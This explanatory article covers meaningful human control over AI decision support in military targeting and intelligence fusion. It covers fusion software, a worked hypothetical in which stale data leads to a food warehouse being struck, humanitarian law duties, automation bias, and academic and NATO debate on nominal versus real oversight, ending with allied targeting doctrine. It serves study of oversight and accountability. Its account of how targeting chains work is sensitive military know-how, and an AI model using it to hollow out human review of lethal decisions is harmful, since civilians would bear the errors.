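# Meaningful human control over AI in military targeting and intelligence fusion

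## How AI is used in intelligence fusion and targeting

Meaningful human control over AI in military targeting means control by people who have the time, information, understanding and power to change what happens, and who can be held responsible for it. Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and check the result. Many military staffs still do this with maps, printed reports and spreadsheets, but a growing number of armed forces use software, including AI, to combine sensor data and suggest targets, while a person formally makes the decision. How much that person can control depends a good deal on how the information was processed before it reached them.

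### Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance

The data for intelligence fusion and targeting comes from intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). NATO's public guide *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* distinguishes surveillance, the prolonged watching of a target, from reconnaissance, a quicker mission to answer one specific military question. Intelligence is what analysts produce when they fuse the results with other information. Aircraft, satellites and soldiers on the ground collect the data, analysts interpret it, and commanders or political leaders act on it.

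Murray (2016) wrote in *How NATO Makes the Unknown Known* that surveillance and reconnaissance help to answer what, when and where, while several sources combined can answer how and why. A satellite image can show forty crates beside a building at noon on a Tuesday, but a person or a system has to infer that the crates hold shells and that an army is storing them for an offensive.

A fusion system is software that combines data from several sensors and sources into one picture of objects, places and people. Armed forces want it mainly because they collect far more data than they can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS on the US military's main targeting platform, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of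 the company's imagery. Incompatible formats add to the problem. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports used to sit in separate systems, and analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon programme behind the platform, recalled that people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cukor is not a neutral source, but the complaint is common.

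### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision support system detects, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort the outputs into descriptions (this vehicle is here), predictions (this column will probably move north) and recommendations (nominate this building). A system may produce one kind or all of them. Some systems don't use AI, and older ones ran on rules that experts wrote by hand. Machine learning and large language models have revived debate about these systems because they can process many kinds of data together.

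*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) uses a more demanding definition for AI-enabled systems. Such a system must take in data of all sorts, generate information suited to each user, let users build their own displays, automate steps that follow a decision, share its store of knowledge with other users and connect directly to other military systems. It therefore prepares a decision for a person to make and, once they have made it, sends the messages that put it into effect.

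An autonomous weapon system is something else. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on the subject, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes, defines it as a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override but need not. Under the same directive, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. (The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026.)

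Autonomous weapons and decision support systems differ most clearly in how a mistake leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The timing of the legal judgement also differs. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand whether every attack it might make will be lawful, while the user of a decision support system judges a particular target after seeing the recommendation. The safeguard that matters for decision support is therefore whether users can challenge, correct or ignore a wrong output.

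Some systems can serve as either decision support or autonomous weapons, depending on the mode. The Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire on a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. According to Blanchard and Bruun, an operator who passively approves whatever a system recommends also turns decision support into a de facto autonomous weapon. The classification therefore depends on how people use a system as well as on how it was designed, and that use can change over time. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) gives the example of Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and which operators later used for targeting.

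### A warehouse and three legal duties

A hypothetical case illustrates the steps between sensor and strike. Six years ago, an army unit kept ammunition in a warehouse on the edge of a town in a war zone, and an analyst on the other side entered the building in a target database as an ammunition store. The unit left two years later and a food wholesaler took over the lease, but nobody changed the entry.

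This week a drone films trucks at the loading bay, and a detection model labels two of them military, though both the army and civilian hauliers drive trucks of that type. That afternoon, a phone that intelligence officers link to an enemy supply officer connects to the network nearby while he is buying fuel at the station next door. The fusion software attaches the old entry, the trucks and the phone to the building, labels it "probable arms depot" and places it ninth on a list of sixty suggested targets. A dozen people work in the warehouse by day, and there is a block of flats across the road.

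Anyone who decides to attack a target has three duties under international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out, and customary law imposes much the same duties on states that have not ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An arms depot is a military objective, but a food warehouse ordinarily is not, even if the attacker sincerely believes it is. The legal test for the attacker's conduct, however, is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available.

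Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. The attacker must call off the strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Even if the warehouse did hold shells, the attacker would have to weigh the expected harm to the people in the flats against the advantage of destroying it.

Precautions in attack are the practical steps that make the other two duties possible. Those who plan or decide on an attack must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The duty to verify is the most relevant to software, because it requires somebody to find out whether the label the software gives a target is correct.

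Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement both that people may rely on automated tools to inform these judgements and that this reliance has limits, though states have not settled where the limits lie. Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets and weighing the harm, whatever technology they use.

### From sensor to strike

Military doctrines divide targeting into different steps. Blanchard and Bruun condense several doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap and can loop back to earlier ones. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how a US Army corps practises the middle of this sequence in exercises. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out the unlawful ones, prioritise the rest,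 assign them to units and fire. The standard American planning cycle for air strikes takes 72 hours from guidance to execution, but there is a separate, quicker process for targets that appear unexpectedly.

**Sensor data.** The software matches video, images, signals and reports by location and time. People decide where to point the sensors, based partly on what they already have on file. In the invented case, the drone is over the warehouse because the warehouse is in the database, so the stale entry has affected the evidence before any algorithm analyzes an image.

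**Object detection.** A computer-vision model searches each image for the kinds of object it was trained to find. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an article by practitioners, lists missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships among the objects that one set of algorithms can find in optical and radar images. CSIS describes a user seeing a yellow box around a possible target in a live feed. An analyst should then confirm or reject the label. Soldiers in the exercises that Probasco studied noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and had the developers improve it. A type of truck that both soldiers and civilians drive is a harder problem, because a label that correctly identifies the vehicle can still be wrong about its owner. According to the practitioners' article, detections go to the whole staff in real time once processing is done. Many people can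 therefore see a wrong label before an analyst rejects it.

**Matching.** The software then has to determine which detections, from different sensors and times, belong to the same object. It can compare their position, time and type, each with a margin of error. A phone's estimated location may cover a circle that includes the warehouse, the fuel station and half the street. People can inspect the match if the system lets them open the underlying sources. Blanchard and Bruun note that the link may be even looser when the target is a person, since software can flag someone because their pattern of daily life correlates with that of existing suspects.

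A small calculation shows how much a bad match can matter. The numbers are invented, and real systems may combine evidence in other ways. Suppose that one in ten buildings of this type in the area is an arms depot, which makes the starting odds 1 to 9. Suppose also that each of the three clues (the database entry, the trucks and the phone) is three times as likely to turn up at a depot as at an ordinary warehouse. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three for each of them:

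1 × 3 × 3 × 3 to 9 = 27 to 9, a probability of 75 percent.

Without the phone, which was next door, the odds drop to 9 to 9, or 50 percent. Without the stale entry as well, they drop to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Even 25 percent gives the trucks too much weight. If a drone watches a building for days because of an old file, a truck that looks military will eventually pull up, whether or not the building is a depot. An officer who sees only "75 percent" can't tell that two of the three clues are worthless.

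**Ranking.** The software scores and sorts the candidates, for example by how well they fit the commander's priorities, how strong the evidence is and how soon the chance to strike may pass. People set the priorities and can reorder the list. The inflated 75 percent does more harm at this stage because it moves the warehouse above buildings with thinner but sound evidence.

**Nomination.** Somebody proposes the warehouse for attack, and it enters the formal target list with a file of supporting material. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe American air planners building their list from spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggle to keep consistent, and warn that mix-ups between versions could harm civilians or friendly troops. They argue that one shared platform would remove those mix-ups. It probably would, but it would not correct an entry that is four years out of date,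 and every headquarters would then have the same outdated entry.

**Validation** is the step where people check that the target is lawful, correctly identified, current and useful to the objective. Software can present the file, show recent images and flag nearby schools or hospitals if someone has recorded them. This step, above all, should catch earlier errors. Finding the date of the original entry in the warehouse file gives a reviewer a reason to ask for a fresh look. Reviewers who see only the label and three supporting icons are checking the system's conclusion against the same material that produced it.

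*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) discusses the American strike of 28 February 2026 that hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people. Press reports indicate that intelligence staff knew relevant parts of the target database were outdated. A former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate targets every three to five years, and that records had gone years without review. When Woodcock and Dorsey wrote in July 2026, the Pentagon had issued no official statement, and accounts of AI's role rested on press reports. They argue that the AI carried an existing mistake into operations faster, with less opportunity to check it.

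**Choice of weapon.** Planners match the weapon to the target and to the damage they want. Making a building unusable for a week takes less force than destroying what is inside it. The software can propose aircraft or artillery units and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and a planner picks one. Staff also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians. All of these steps depend on how the target has been labelled. If a building is labelled an "arms depot", a planner may choose a heavier weapon than they would for an ordinary warehouse, to destroy the stored ammunition, and staff may count the residents across the road in the estimate but assume that nobody inside the building is a civilian.

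**Approval.** The system routes the file to a person with the authority to approve the strike, whose rank depends on doctrine and on the expected harm. That person can approve it, reject it or ask for more information. By this stage the approver takes it as given that the building is an arms depot, and weighs the value of destroying it against the risk to the flats. If the identification is wrong, that assessment is worthless, even if the approver made it carefully and honestly.

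**Attack.** After a person approves, the US Army's system can pass the target data and the fire order straight to artillery units, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. This removes copying errors, which are a hazard, but also a few of the people who might have noticed something odd while copying the data. Operators can keep watching through the sensors, and they must still cancel the attack if they see signs that the target is civilian, such as workers unloading sacks of flour. With fifty-nine other targets on the list, though, they may not be watching.

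**Assessment.** Software can help compare images from before and after the strike, and analysts judge the effect. If they check only whether the building is gone, they will record the destruction of an arms depot, and that record becomes part of the data for the next round. A better question is why nothing inside exploded, but nobody is likely to ask it unless the assessment covers the identification of the target as well as the damage. Otherwise, the mistake can be recorded as a success, and anyone who later uses that record to measure the system's performance will count it in the system's favour.

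### How a recommendation shapes the decision

A person may reject any recommendation in this chain, but the chain can still influence the decision because it determines what the person sees, the order in which it appears, and how it is labeled.

Selection is the hardest of these effects to notice. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a system that prioritises targets influences which ones its user sees and focuses on. A commander can remove a bad target from the list, but cannot easily notice that the system has left out a building, such as a real depot two streets away or a clinic that should have changed the plan. These systems are designed to reduce a crowded battlefield to the features that seem relevant, so a display can mislead its user even when every component works as intended.

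The order of a target list affects how closely each target is reviewed, because reviewers have limited time. A reviewer with two hours for sixty targets has an average of two minutes for each. If the reviewer spends twenty minutes on each of the first three, about one minute remains for each of the others.

When a system labels a building a "probable arms depot", operators tend to ask whether there is any reason to reject the label rather than what the building is, and on a busy day they easily find none. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes this worse. Woodcock and Dorsey call this arrangement a "choice architecture", in which operators increasingly ratify outputs and less often question the underlying intelligence. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that a "human in the loop",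 a person who must authorise the use of force, may provide only the appearance of control if they become involved only at the end. She adds that focusing on this last moment draws scrutiny away from the earlier preparation of the data.

Other sources are less concerned. CSIS argues that the American platform can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, because people still validate the AI's labels. But its performance evidence covers speed and staff numbers, not how often the validators catch a wrong label. Georgia Tech (2026) stresses that AI operates inside processes for gathering intelligence, evaluating options and assessing damage that the US military refined over decades of trial and error. This argument has some merit, since human staffs also filter, rank and label information, and no general has ever read all the raw reports. An approver in 1990 could have approved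 the same warehouse as a target based on an equally outdated card in a filing cabinet.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the idea that decision-support software merely assists. Drawing on a case study of reported Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that it now plays a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which are legally significant acts in themselves. The software can also be harder to question than a human analyst. An approver can ask an analyst why a warehouse is on the target list and learn that the entry is old and that a phone was only somewhere nearby. The approver can learn this from a fused label only if the system's designers kept the date, source and margin of error attached to it, and if there is time to look.

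## What meaningful human control means

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, called on the UK government to regulate such weapons and asked for a "robust definition of meaningful human control over individual attacks". Wood (2026), a philosopher who reviews the history of the term, notes that neither Moyes nor Article 36 explained in any detail what the definition should contain. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, credit Article 36 with distinguishing meaningful control from perfunctory control, in which a person signs off on an attack without being able to judge it.

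A group of governmental experts at the United Nations has met formally on autonomous weapons since 2017. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists the meaning of control among the most contentious topics in the group's debates. The debate has produced many near-synonyms. Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, list four verbs (such as "ensuring"), five adjectives (such as "sufficient") and nine nouns (such as "judgment") in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. These combine into 180 possible phrases, and they say the list is incomplete. The UN group now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks the term probably changed because some states found the older one too political, and he sees no change in the underlying idea. Individual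 states have their own phrases, such as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Delegates have also begun to discuss nominal human control, in which a person is present, perhaps mainly because a policy requires one, but has too little time, understanding or power to affect the result. Boardman and McNeish call this an illusion of control and warn that the person may become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for the system's actions as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

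Human control can be merely nominal even when a weapon doesn't fire by itself. Decision support may be even more prone to this than autonomous weapons, because a human's sign-off can always be cited as evidence of control. Amoroso and colleagues have therefore extended the concept of meaningful human control to decision support, relying on earlier attempts to work out what makes control meaningful.

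### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that policymakers and designers still lacked a detailed theory of meaningful human control, and they proposed one. They built on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, in which a person has "guidance control" over an action when it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons. Wood gives the example of a thermostat that he sets to 72 degrees Fahrenheit. The temperature is still his doing even though the thermostat adjusts the heating all day without him.

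Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two conditions from this. Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and people must be able to demonstrate and verify that it does. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes tracing more practically as the presence of one or more people who can control the system and who bear moral responsibility for its actions. Wood points out that "moral" here also covers plain facts such as "this object is a tank".

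The most important fact in the warehouse example is that a food wholesaler took over the lease four years ago. One can test tracking by changing that fact and checking whether the software's output changes. The fusion software would have produced the same label, 75 percent figure and ninth place whether or not the wholesaler had moved in, because nobody had entered the new tenant in the database. The software did respond to another reason, the commander's wish to destroy arms depots, so a system can closely track the reasons for a strike while having no data on the reasons against it.

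Tracing fails in a less obvious way. The approval is signed, so anyone can find out who authorised the strike. But the approver believed the building was a depot and did not know how it got that label. The analyst who made the original entry knew the reason for it and was right at the time. Nobody in the chain understood both what the building is now and what the recommendation was based on.

Wood objects that the tracking condition is too strong. His thermostat can't detect that a visiting colleague with a medical condition needs a warmer room. If he forgets to turn it up, he has failed his colleague, but he hasn't lost control of the thermostat. He also argues that international law doesn't require weapons to respond to moral reasons, because weapons don't make decisions. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air is using it criminally but still controls it.

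This objection has more force for weapons than for decision support. Armies don't expect a rifle to register that a building has changed hands, but they buy fusion software largely to keep up with such changes. The tracking condition is also less odd than Wood suggests if the "decision-making system" includes the staff as well as the software, since people can notice the flour sacks even if the software can't. His distinction between lacking control and neglecting it is still useful. If the file gave the date of the entry and the approver had an hour to read it, the approver had control and neglected it. If the software had dropped the date, the approver never had control over that part of the decision, and it would be more useful to question whoever designed the display.

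### Six dimensions of control

Tracking and tracing are hard to use as a checklist. A NATO exploratory team tried to make the concept more practical by dividing it into six dimensions, and a later NATO research group, HFM-330, built on those dimensions. Boardman and McNeish stress that each dimension is a matter of degree. The table restates each one as an answerable question about the warehouse.

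| Dimension | Question about the warehouse | Sign of nominal control |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Could the approver reject the target, postpone it or send it back for a fresh look? | Anyone who sends a target back must justify it to a superior, while anyone who approves need not |
| Ability to influence the system | Can a reviewer detach the phone from the building and see the 75 percent fall to 50? | The reviewer can add a comment, but the score and the ranking stay the same |
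| Time | How long did the reviewer have, and how long does it take to check the entry and get a new image? | The reviewer had two minutes and the check takes twenty |
| Understanding of the situation | Could the approver say, before deciding, who uses the building and how many people are inside by day? | The approver knew about the flats but not about the dozen workers |
| Understanding of the system | Can the reviewer name the three clues behind the label, with their dates and sources? | The reviewer knows only that the system is "75 percent sure" |
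| Ability to predict the system | Can the reviewer say in advance how the model will label a civilian lorry of a type the army also drives? | The reviewer's forecasts for a set of test images are no better than guesses |

The two kinds of understanding are easy to confuse. An officer who grew up in the town might know every business on the street but not how the software matches phones to buildings, while an engineer might know the matching algorithm thoroughly but have never heard of the wholesaler. Either might catch the error, in different ways, but an approver who lacks both kinds of knowledge can rely only on the label.

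Improving one dimension can also weaken another. Showing a reviewer the history of all three clues helps them understand the system but takes up their time. An army has to decide how many targets one person should review in a shift, because adding information to the screen can't resolve this trade-off.

HFM-330 also wrote a working description of control, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. Humans have control when they have the "ability to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", so as to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, now or later. An earlier version by Boardman and Butcher mentioned only enabling "the best possible operational outcomes". Adding prevention matters in the warehouse case, where the best anyone could have done was stop the strike. The description still depends mostly on the word "informed". An approver who gets the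 explosion they wanted, on time, has achieved a desired effect, and the only reason to deny that they were in control is that they were misinformed about the building.

### The NATO group's final report

*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), the final report of the HFM-330 group in NATO's Science and Technology Organization, classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether it is direct or indirect. The group worked on the subject for about four years, and its report, dated December 2025, was released on 14 January 2026.

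According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the NATO report found broad agreement that human control is necessary but differing views on what it involves in practice. The report's main conclusion is that meaningful human control belongs to a "socio-technical system", meaning the people, the organisation and the machines together, rather than being a single feature that a system has or lacks, and that it needs attention throughout the life of the AI. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* adds that the report offers 17 possible methods, in areas including technical design, situational awareness and training. A "holistic bowtie model" is meant to connect the methods across levels, from a person working with a machine to organisations and whole societies.

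Boardman and McNeish, drawing on the group's work, explain why the group looked beyond the moment of use. People often describe an operator as "in the loop", "on" it (watching and able to step in) or "out" of it. But the operator may be unable to exercise control if an enemy jams the link, events move too quickly, or there are more systems or more data than people can follow. Control then has to come earlier, through limits set by people who have thought through the legal and moral problems in advance. Those people also need others to have done their part. Boardman and McNeish list regulation, system specification, interface design, training data, testing, rules of engagement and an organisational culture in which staff report mistakes among the things control depends on.

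Control beforehand could have been quite simple in the warehouse case. Staff could have set the software to ignore any database entry older than two years until an analyst renewed it. The building would then have had no file at the start of the week, and perhaps no drone overhead. Whoever set that rule would have influenced the outcome more than the approver did.

The group's conclusion sets a standard that is hard to fail. If control belongs to the whole organisation over the whole life of a system, an army accused of a bad strike can always point to a training course or a design review as its contribution to control. The 17 methods should help people who are building or buying a system, but finding out whether people controlled a particular strike requires a way to measure that control. The summary of a NATO STO symposium on human control in information warfare called for "robust evaluation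 metrics".

### Extended control for decision support

Amoroso and colleagues start from three roles that people are supposed to play in the use of weapons: catching failures (the "fail-safe" role), answering for what happens, and acting as moral agents where lives are at stake. For decision support, they put most weight on catching failures. A decision support system always leaves the final choice to a person, but they argue that this doesn't ensure the role is filled, because time pressure, too much information and incentives from superiors often prevent that person from checking anything or disagreeing. They call the result a "façade of control".

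To say what real control would require, they adapt a 2021 position paper on autonomous weapons by the International Committee of the Red Cross. In their rendering of it, human decision-makers must be in a position to assess whether a weapon's operation is limited to legitimate military targets, and to intervene if necessary. With decision support the main danger lies in what the machine leads people to believe, so the authors write a parallel requirement. Decision-makers must be in a position to:

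- assess whether what the system claims to have perceived is true;
- form a considered, well-informed judgement about its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them; and
- filter the system's information and advice.

This is stricter than a right of veto because it requires a person to assess whether the system's information is true. The warehouse approver could say no at any time but could not find out whether the building was a depot.

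Much of Amoroso and colleagues' argument concerns scarcity of time, which they divide into two kinds. Inherent scarcity comes from the situation itself. A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Some strategists hope that AI could detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. Even a detector with an excellent average record can raise a rare false alarm, and the consequences would be so severe that people would have to verify every warning. Verification takes even longer if the system is opaque. It could take as much time as the AI had saved, or more.

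Induced scarcity is a shortage of time that the organisation creates. Their example is reported Israeli practice in Gaza, where, according to press investigations, superiors expected reviewers to keep pace with the machine and judged them by the number of targets they produced. The warehouse is another example. It has stood on the edge of the town for years and will be there next week. The reviewer has two minutes for it only because the software listed sixty buildings and the staff allowed two hours. If a proper check takes twenty minutes, two hours is enough for six buildings, and the full list needs twenty hours. A commander who wants meaningful control has to allow the twenty hours or shorten the list.

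The paper also describes an incentive problem. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Reviewers are therefore less free to choose than the "reject" button on the screen suggests, because using it could end their careers.

The paper proposes three remedies. Designers should build interfaces around human limits, which can mean deliberately slowing the decisions with the highest stakes. Armed forces should make clear who is responsible for what along the chain of command. Training should teach reflective scepticism about the system's output as well as operating procedure. The paper favours a treaty to make these measures binding, but concedes that the prospects for one are poor and suggests national doctrine and military manuals as the second-best route.

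Their requirement has its own gap, because a person can be "in a position to" assess a recommendation and still not assess it. An army could satisfy the requirement by giving its reviewers plenty of time and full access to the sources, and still strike the warehouse because the reviewer on duty didn't check them. It is also unclear whether the approver must personally be able to assess the system's claims, which few senior commanders could do alone, or may depend on an analyst who can.

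### Is the term too vague for law?

The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik argues that meaningful human control is a poor tool for making law or policy because it is ambiguous and has no unifying theory. Boardman and McNeish report that several states have made similar arguments at the UN. For example, a lawyer can't tell a commander that two minutes per target is unlawful if there is no agreed minimum time for control to be meaningful.

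But humanitarian law already relies on open terms. The duties in the warehouse case depend on which precautions are "feasible" and what civilian harm would be "excessive", and no treaty puts a number on either. Those terms have decades of military manuals and legal argument behind them, which "meaningful" doesn't yet have. Kwik himself wants to repair the concept, and calls turning it into a concrete framework a "paramount first step". He has proposed one for autonomous weapons, centred on the system and its operating environment. Calvert objects that the operator is the only human in that framework.

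Definitions of meaningful human control also agree more than their varied wording suggests. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, who are critics of the concept, draw four common elements from earlier reviews by Ekelhof and Eklund. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to do so. The system must be predictable and reliable, which takes good design and extensive testing. A framework of accountability must cover the system's whole life. These elements overlap heavily with NATO's six dimensions. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much of each is enough.

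The amount of human control required probably has to vary with the circumstances, and rules can specify how. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggested in 2021 that states write "if-then" rules, in which the "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part states what a human must do. Applied to decision support, such a rule might read: if the target is a building, its database entry is more than two years old and civilians live within a hundred metres, then a second analyst must obtain and examine a new image before nomination. This rule is precise but narrow, so an army would need a great many like it.

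Engineers have gone further with automated driving, where Calvert describes a method he and his colleagues developed to score how much meaningful control each person involved with a vehicle, such as its driver, can exert. The method is some evidence that meaningful control can be measured, but measuring it is easier in road traffic than in war because other drivers aren't trying to deceive the car.

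### Is it the wrong demand?

Wood objects mainly to the phrase "over individual attacks". He argues that requiring a person to directly control each attack amounts to a ban in disguise. It would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, because these have to react faster than people can. It might even rule out a shell that scatters several warheads over an area, since the gunner can't foresee the conditions in which each one will land.

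Wood would place human control before launch. Borrowing a distinction from Sean Welsh, he separates the "firing loop", where a weapon carries out its rules, from the "policy loop", where people write them. For example, an anti-tank weapon might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it only at night, when the bulldozers stand idle. In Wood's view, the commander still controls the weapon even though nobody watches it after launch, provided the commander understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending".

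Wood argues that AI decision support can undermine human control even when a person looks at every target. He regards it as the typical "will-offloading" system. The machine gives its recommendation before the human has formed a view, and people who trust the system more than themselves begin to defer to it. In his view, they then control nothing, even if they make every strike decision themselves. He allows that not all decision support works this way, and that design and training make a large difference.

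Wood anticipates the reply that setting the parameters of a target list is the same as setting the limits of an autonomous weapon. He answers that the user of an autonomous weapon must think through the whole engagement beforehand, knowing that the weapon will soon be beyond their control, whereas the user of decision support comes in only after the software has produced its output. This distinction is too sharp, because an officer can carelessly set a weapon's limits to what the manufacturer recommended, and a staff can think hard about what its software should count as evidence of a depot. Wood also assumes throughout that everyone acts in good faith, which leaves out the commander who wants a long list and would rather not know how the software produced it.

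His argument is more persuasive about where to look for control. In the warehouse case, the approver is part of the firing loop. The policy loop contains the rules on how old an entry may be, how near a phone must be to count, and how many targets one reviewer handles. A more attentive approver would not fix most of what went wrong if those rules stayed the same.

### Command or control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "control" with "command". Australian doctrine, which they quote, gives command five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. In military usage, control is narrower, meaning authority over part of what subordinate organisations do. Under mission command, NATO's overarching philosophy, a commander states the intent and the acceptable risk and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve the aim. Hepworth and colleagues would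 treat an AI-enabled machine as such a subordinate. They argue that close control assumes micromanagement, depends on communications that an enemy will try to cut, and gives up the speed for which the army bought the machine. Devitt had already introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a scheme of "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients leave for their future medical care.

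This is a fairly good description of how armies work, since generals do not control battalions the way a driver controls a car. But the comparison between machines and subordinates is weaker than the argument requires. The paper lists the principles of mission command beside an earlier assessment of whether machines can meet them. The answer is yes only for competence and the acceptance of risk, "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative, and no for mutual trust. The paper also defines meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene, which is narrower than the NATO group's definition. If control also includes limits that people set in advance, much of the disagreement is about how to define the term.

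Decision support fits the command model badly for another reason. Mission command describes orders going down to someone who carries them out, while a recommendation goes up to someone who decides. The fusion software in the warehouse case is closer to a member of the commander's staff than to a unit in the field. The risk is that the machine ends up directing the human, which military slang calls a "minotaur" team, as opposed to a "centaur" team, in which the human directs the machine. Lushenko and Sparrow found that American military cadets were more willing to deploy in a centaur team. An approver who accepts whatever the list recommends is in practice working in a minotaur team, despite being formally in command.

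The paper also says that a chain of responsibility is always present, because people make a series of decisions before they deploy any system. That is true organisationally, and in the warehouse case somebody did sign the approval. But the tracing condition requires a person who understood what they were approving, and a complete chain of command may not include one.

### Control spread over many people

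Ekelhof argued in 2019 that military decision-making distributes control among many people, some of whom may have no direct link to the weapon. Control is therefore unlikely to be exercised in one place at one time. In the warehouse case, the people with some influence include the analyst who made the database entry, whoever was responsible for keeping the database current, the officer who sent the drone, the developers of the detection model, the reviewer and the approver. Chiodo points to integrators, an often neglected group who link a system's developers with its users. An integrator might well have decided whether the entry's date would appear next to the label.

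It is unfair to expect approvers to check everything themselves. A commander can reasonably rely on other people's checks and still be in control of a strike. But distributing the checks also lets everyone assume that someone else has done them. The approver trusts that the reviewer validated the target, the reviewer trusts the database, and the database staff expect a reviewer to notice anything out of date. Each of them contributes to control, yet a food warehouse can still be approved as a target.

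One way to test distributed control is to check, for each fact on which the lawfulness of the strike depended, whether somebody knew it or had the job of finding it out, and could have stopped the attack or reached someone who could. The decisive fact about the warehouse was its current use. If a named analyst had to recheck every entry after two years and could suspend a target while doing so, the army had control in this respect, even if the analyst made a mistake. If nobody had that job, the army lacked that control, however careful the approver was.

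## What allied targeting doctrine requires of human decision-makers

Armed forces had written rules on who may add a building to a target list, and who may order an attack on it, well before they bought AI for targeting. NATO's main text is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), usually called AJP-3.9. It assigns particular commanders and staffs much of the checking that could have saved the food warehouse, but it sets no limit on how old their evidence may be.

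### Which texts apply

NATO issued the current edition of its targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, on 9 November 2021, and GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, lists that edition as active. The doctrine is publicly available guidance for commanders and their staffs, and member states can record reservations about the parts they don't accept. Figures for a given operation, such as how much civilian harm a commander may accept, are in that operation's plans and directives. Target material is routinely classified "NATO SECRET".

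American commanders must follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The edition of 28 September 2018 is public, but it is harder to confirm that it is still in force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's March 2025 chart, *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), lists the publication without an edition date, and according to its legend, web access to current publications requires a CAC, the Pentagon's identity card. In a coalition, American commanders should follow the multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified. In 2021, however, the United States reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO targeting because it defines a "target" more narrowly than NATO does.

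NATO has no method of its own for estimating collateral damage. It uses an American instruction of April 2018, CJCSI 3160.01C, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, unless the directive for an operation names another method. NATO calls this the "current" American method, so a newer edition would presumably replace it.

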